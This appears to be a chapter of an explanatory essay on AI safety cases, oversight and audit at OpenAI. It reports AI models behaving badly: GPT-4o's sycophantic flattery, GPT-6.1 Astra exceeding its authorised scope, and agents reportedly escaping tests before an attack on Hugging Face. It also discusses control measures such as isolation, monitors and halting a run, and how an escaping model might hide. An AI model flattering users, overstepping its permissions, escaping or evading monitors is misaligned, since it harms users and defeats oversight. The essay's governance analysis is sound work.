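A safety case requires a developer to argue why its test results together show that a system is safe, which passing a list of separate tests does not. California already requires safety cases for automated cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to a given context, so a safety case for internal use would not cover public release. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power also use safety cases, and proposes them for AI companies' own rules and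 for government regulation.

For a training run, the main claim might be that the model won't harm anyone outside the company. The developer could support it with three smaller claims: the model can't reach the internet, monitors would detect an attempt, and staff could stop the run before any damage. Each needs evidence. The developer could test the first claim by attempting escapes, the second by mixing recordings of known misbehaviour into the monitored activity, and the third by running timed drills.

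Writing the argument down makes its hidden assumptions easier to question. Suppose the isolation, the monitors and the power to stop the run each fail once in 20 serious attempts. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in 8,000 attempts. But a model clever enough to escape may also be better at hiding. If the monitors miss half of the attempts that get past the isolation, the combined rate rises to one in 800, even though the other two protections are as reliable as before. This is a practical concern with Astra because its reasoning is less revealing.

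OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it has also arranged for outside assessors to do work that complements them.

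A safety case for a model in training has to be kept up to date because the model keeps changing. An aircraft maker can write a safety case for a finished design, but a case that was sound in the first week of training may describe a much weaker model than the one that exists in the sixth. The developer therefore has to state what would make the case invalid, such as a jump in cyber scores, a new tool or a successful escape, and stop the run if any of those conditions occurs. OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold.

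## Who decides, and who checks

The person who reviews a safety case, or a simpler set of test results, and decides whether it is good enough usually works for the AI company that wants to sell the model. How much others can trust the decision therefore depends on who else can block the release and what outsiders can learn about the decision afterwards.

### From test results to a release at OpenAI

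Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its April 2025 policy on severe harm, testing teams run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews evidence of catastrophic risk. The group can decide whether the model has reached a danger threshold, or ask for further testing, such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study.

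If the model has reached a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one, how well the protections work, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or recommends stronger safeguards or a narrower release.

The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision. He can make it without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". He also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

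| Who | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing teams | What the results show | The Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for more tests |
| Safety Advisory Group | Whether the model has reached a threshold, and whether to recommend release | The chief executive or his delegate |
| Chief executive or delegate | Whether to release the model, and which remaining risks to accept | The board |
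| Board | Whether to reverse the decision or require a different course | Nobody within OpenAI |

One argument for giving one person the final decision is that a committee could block good releases indefinitely without anyone being clearly responsible. But the chief executive could overrule the group and later replace the members who objected. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to tell the public when the chief executive has overruled the group.

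The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but the framework doesn't require its approval before a launch. The board could reverse a launch, but that would not undo an attack carried out on the first day.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the board and this committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thinks the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He is only one member, but he will probably ask harder questions than a less worried member would.

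OpenAI now requires safety reviews between research, internal use and release, but it says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the group may not see them all. The group's formal remit also covers only the three catastrophic dangers that the framework tracks, so the group has no reason to examine whether ChatGPT handles an asthma attack properly.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

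The Safety Advisory Group depends on the quality of the reports it receives. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and added that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity.

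OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. On 18 August a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for each of the three tracked dangers reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Neither side disputes that OpenAI divided the work by subject, so they mostly disagree about whether the result still counts as a team.

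Dividing the work by subject lets a cyber specialist sit with the engineers and raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a central team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten. However, some dangers cross subjects. Suppose the cyber lead finds that a model can break into servers but trusts the isolation around it, while another lead, who finds that the model ignores restrictions, assumes it can't do much damage. Each might approve the model, even though the combination makes it dangerous. Jain could catch this if she reads both assessments together.

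OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, after the reported change, so the new arrangement did not stop the company from acting on a warning. But as TNW points out, OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the work.

### A launch that testers had doubts about

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much fuller account of an earlier decision that the company got wrong. OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

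Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests on malicious requests and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they call "vibe checks", and a small number of users tried it. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in the release process. It decided to trust the users' reaction and launch.

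The user trial was a poor way to find this fault, since people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as one of the rewards in training, so the training and the trial both favoured answers that please people. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

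The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's written instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was quick, but the rollout had finished before OpenAI understood the problem.

A vague doubt can justify more testing even when it doesn't justify cancelling a launch. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about three-quarters of the bad updates and a quarter of the good ones. They would be uneasy about 30% of all updates, and only a quarter of those would be bad, so cancelling them all would waste a lot of good work. But an update that made testers uneasy would have a 25% chance of being bad, compared with 10% for updates overall, which is enough to justify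 a few more days of testing. For GPT-4o, the testers could have written conversations in which the user is wrong or about to do something rash, and checked whether the model went along with it.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its process. It promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of a behavioural fault, its failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope. That is some evidence that the change lasted, although exceeding permissions is a more obvious danger than flattering users.

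### What an auditor needs to see

Most of what the public knows about the GPT-4o decision comes from OpenAI itself. An auditor who wanted to check such a decision independently would need records from before, during and after the test. For the refill line, these would be:

- **Criteria dated before testing.** The auditor needs the scope, the pass mark and the definition of a failure in a form that the clinic couldn't have changed later, such as a copy it gave to a third party before the first call.
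- **The exact version tested.** This includes the model, its written instructions, the list of permitted drugs and the connection to the pharmacy, with proof that patients got the same combination.
- **All attempts, including failures.** A summary can leave out a run that somebody abandoned halfway, so the auditor should get the logs from the test system. The phone company's record of calls would show whether any were missing.
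- **Exceptions granted.** The clinic should record every call it excluded and every rule it relaxed, with the reason and the name of the person who agreed. It should also keep any objections from testers.
- **Monitoring after release.** The auditor needs to know which errors reached patients, how long the clinic took to notice them, and what it did next.

In the GPT-4o case, an auditor who saw only the test scores would have found little wrong. The auditor could have learned from the list of criteria that nobody was testing for sycophancy, and from a record of objections that some testers were uneasy and that OpenAI launched anyway.

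An auditor should also be able to report that the company didn't provide enough information. Kim and colleagues include this among the four overall grades in their method for outside assessors. The other three range from failing to meet basic expectations to following industry best practice. Without that grade, an auditor who never saw the failed runs might write a favourable report about the successful ones.

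### Following the procedure and being safe

These records can show whether the clinic followed its own procedure, but the procedure itself may be poor. If the scope covered only daytime calls from people who speak clearly, all five records could be in order while the agent misunderstood callers with slurred speech. To find that out, the auditor would have to make new test calls or have clinicians judge a sample of live ones. An agent may also handle calls well although the clinic lost half of the test records, but then nobody has good grounds for trusting the agent, and the clinic has nothing to compare the next version with.

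Kim and colleagues therefore grade process and outcome separately at each stage of a system's life, from the first idea to monitoring in use. For example, one pair of grades concerns whether the system suits the organisation. The process grade depends on whether the team studied how people do the job now and got agreement to any changes. The outcome grade depends on whether the system fits the way those people work.

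The researchers tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four people about a tool that labelled business documents at a large private company, and seven about one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The company had built its tool largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. A designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a staff member who used the system had no way to find out how it affected the people who needed homes.

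These are useful discoveries that tests of the model alone would probably have missed. But Kim and colleagues collected no data on outcomes in either trial, such as how well the models performed, so they tested mainly the procedural half of their method. The company had already retired its tool, and nobody has measured whether systems improve after this kind of assessment. Six outside experts generally thought the method sound, although one said it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which sells audits, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

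People can check whether a company kept its promises only if those promises are specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on this and similar points. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a supporting quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

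They also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 20% and 60%. Their totals are 45% and 40%, but a company that adopted the better practice on each would get 70%. A company that combined the best practices from the 12 real frameworks would score 54%.

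| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Measures to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance. This is somewhat encouraging, because a company can appoint an auditor without waiting for a scientific discovery. But seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so nobody could show that the company had broken a commitment.

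Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% for its written commitments. A company may do more or less than it has promised, so the score does not measure how safe Anthropic is. The grading also involved judgement, and one of the graders had led the work on the standard they used. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score is out of date.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems, models from different points in training, and access to researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

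Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which rerunning those tests could not reveal. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find faults, but it will also publish its findings.

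Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how such an arrangement can protect an assessor's independence, and how it can fail to. As thezvi reports, Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will therefore know that something is missing, but they may have to trust Apollo's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

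Critics mainly complain that the assessors' access is too narrow. In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators who have the same access as an employee. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

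Those messages matter because people often express doubts in them that never reach a formal report. If an assessor had examined the GPT-4o launch, a tester's message that the model felt odd might have been more useful than the benchmark scores. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list, which could discourage someone with a serious complaint. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

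OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord on "super intelligence", which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so no court could make OpenAI keep an assessor whose findings the company disliked. The assessors can embarrass OpenAI by publishing an unfavourable report, but under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive and the board decide what to release.

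### When a government decides

Companies normally decide who can use their models, but in June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both restrictions depended on who the users were, which is little evidence of how a model behaves.

Altman objected to the government choosing the customers, but not to extensive testing, and a government could require tests without choosing customers. California's motor-vehicle regulator, for example, decides where Waymo may drive but not who may ride in its cars. An AI regulator could require a model to pass certain tests and then let the developer sell it to anyone who meets published conditions. This would address much of the objection, though businesses would still have to wait for the tests.

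Governments can also test for dangers that companies can't fully study. OpenAI points out that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so it can't fully evaluate this risk by itself. A government laboratory could check a model's answers against the classified material without telling the developer the correct answers.

The UK AI Security Institute has technical expertise but no legal power to demand a model before release, so a developer that expects an awkward result or is in a hurry can decline to hand its model over. A list of the models the institute has tested would therefore be a poor guide to the industry unless it also showed which developers had refused.

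### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The act does not require an independent audit before release.

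The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, such as models similar to one already shown to be safe. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

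OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules. The company promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish any important change, with the reasons, within 30 days. For its most capable models in the EU, it will decide every six months whether to update its report on their risks. It will consider an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which could happen often at the pace of releases in 2026.

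When the law holds a company to its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. It can break a commitment to stop at a stated test score, but it probably can't break a statement that it "may consider" stopping. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that California's act requires, but the halt rule for Critical models is in the Preparedness Framework. Even if somebody proved that OpenAI had broken that rule with Astra, this might not violate the framework that the law covers.

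These laws also focus on catastrophes, so a health chatbot that gives hundreds of people slightly bad advice in separate conversations would probably fall outside them. Unless the product counts as a medical device, it may not need a regulator's approval either.

General law can fill some of the gap after something goes wrong. On the day OpenAI announced its outside assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents had escaped, and counts 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it takes the problem seriously, has investigated it openly,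 and is being singled out for something every major AI laboratory has found.

The court hasn't decided yet whether these claims are true. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can ask for internal messages and records of who approved the tests, including some that the embedded assessors can't read.
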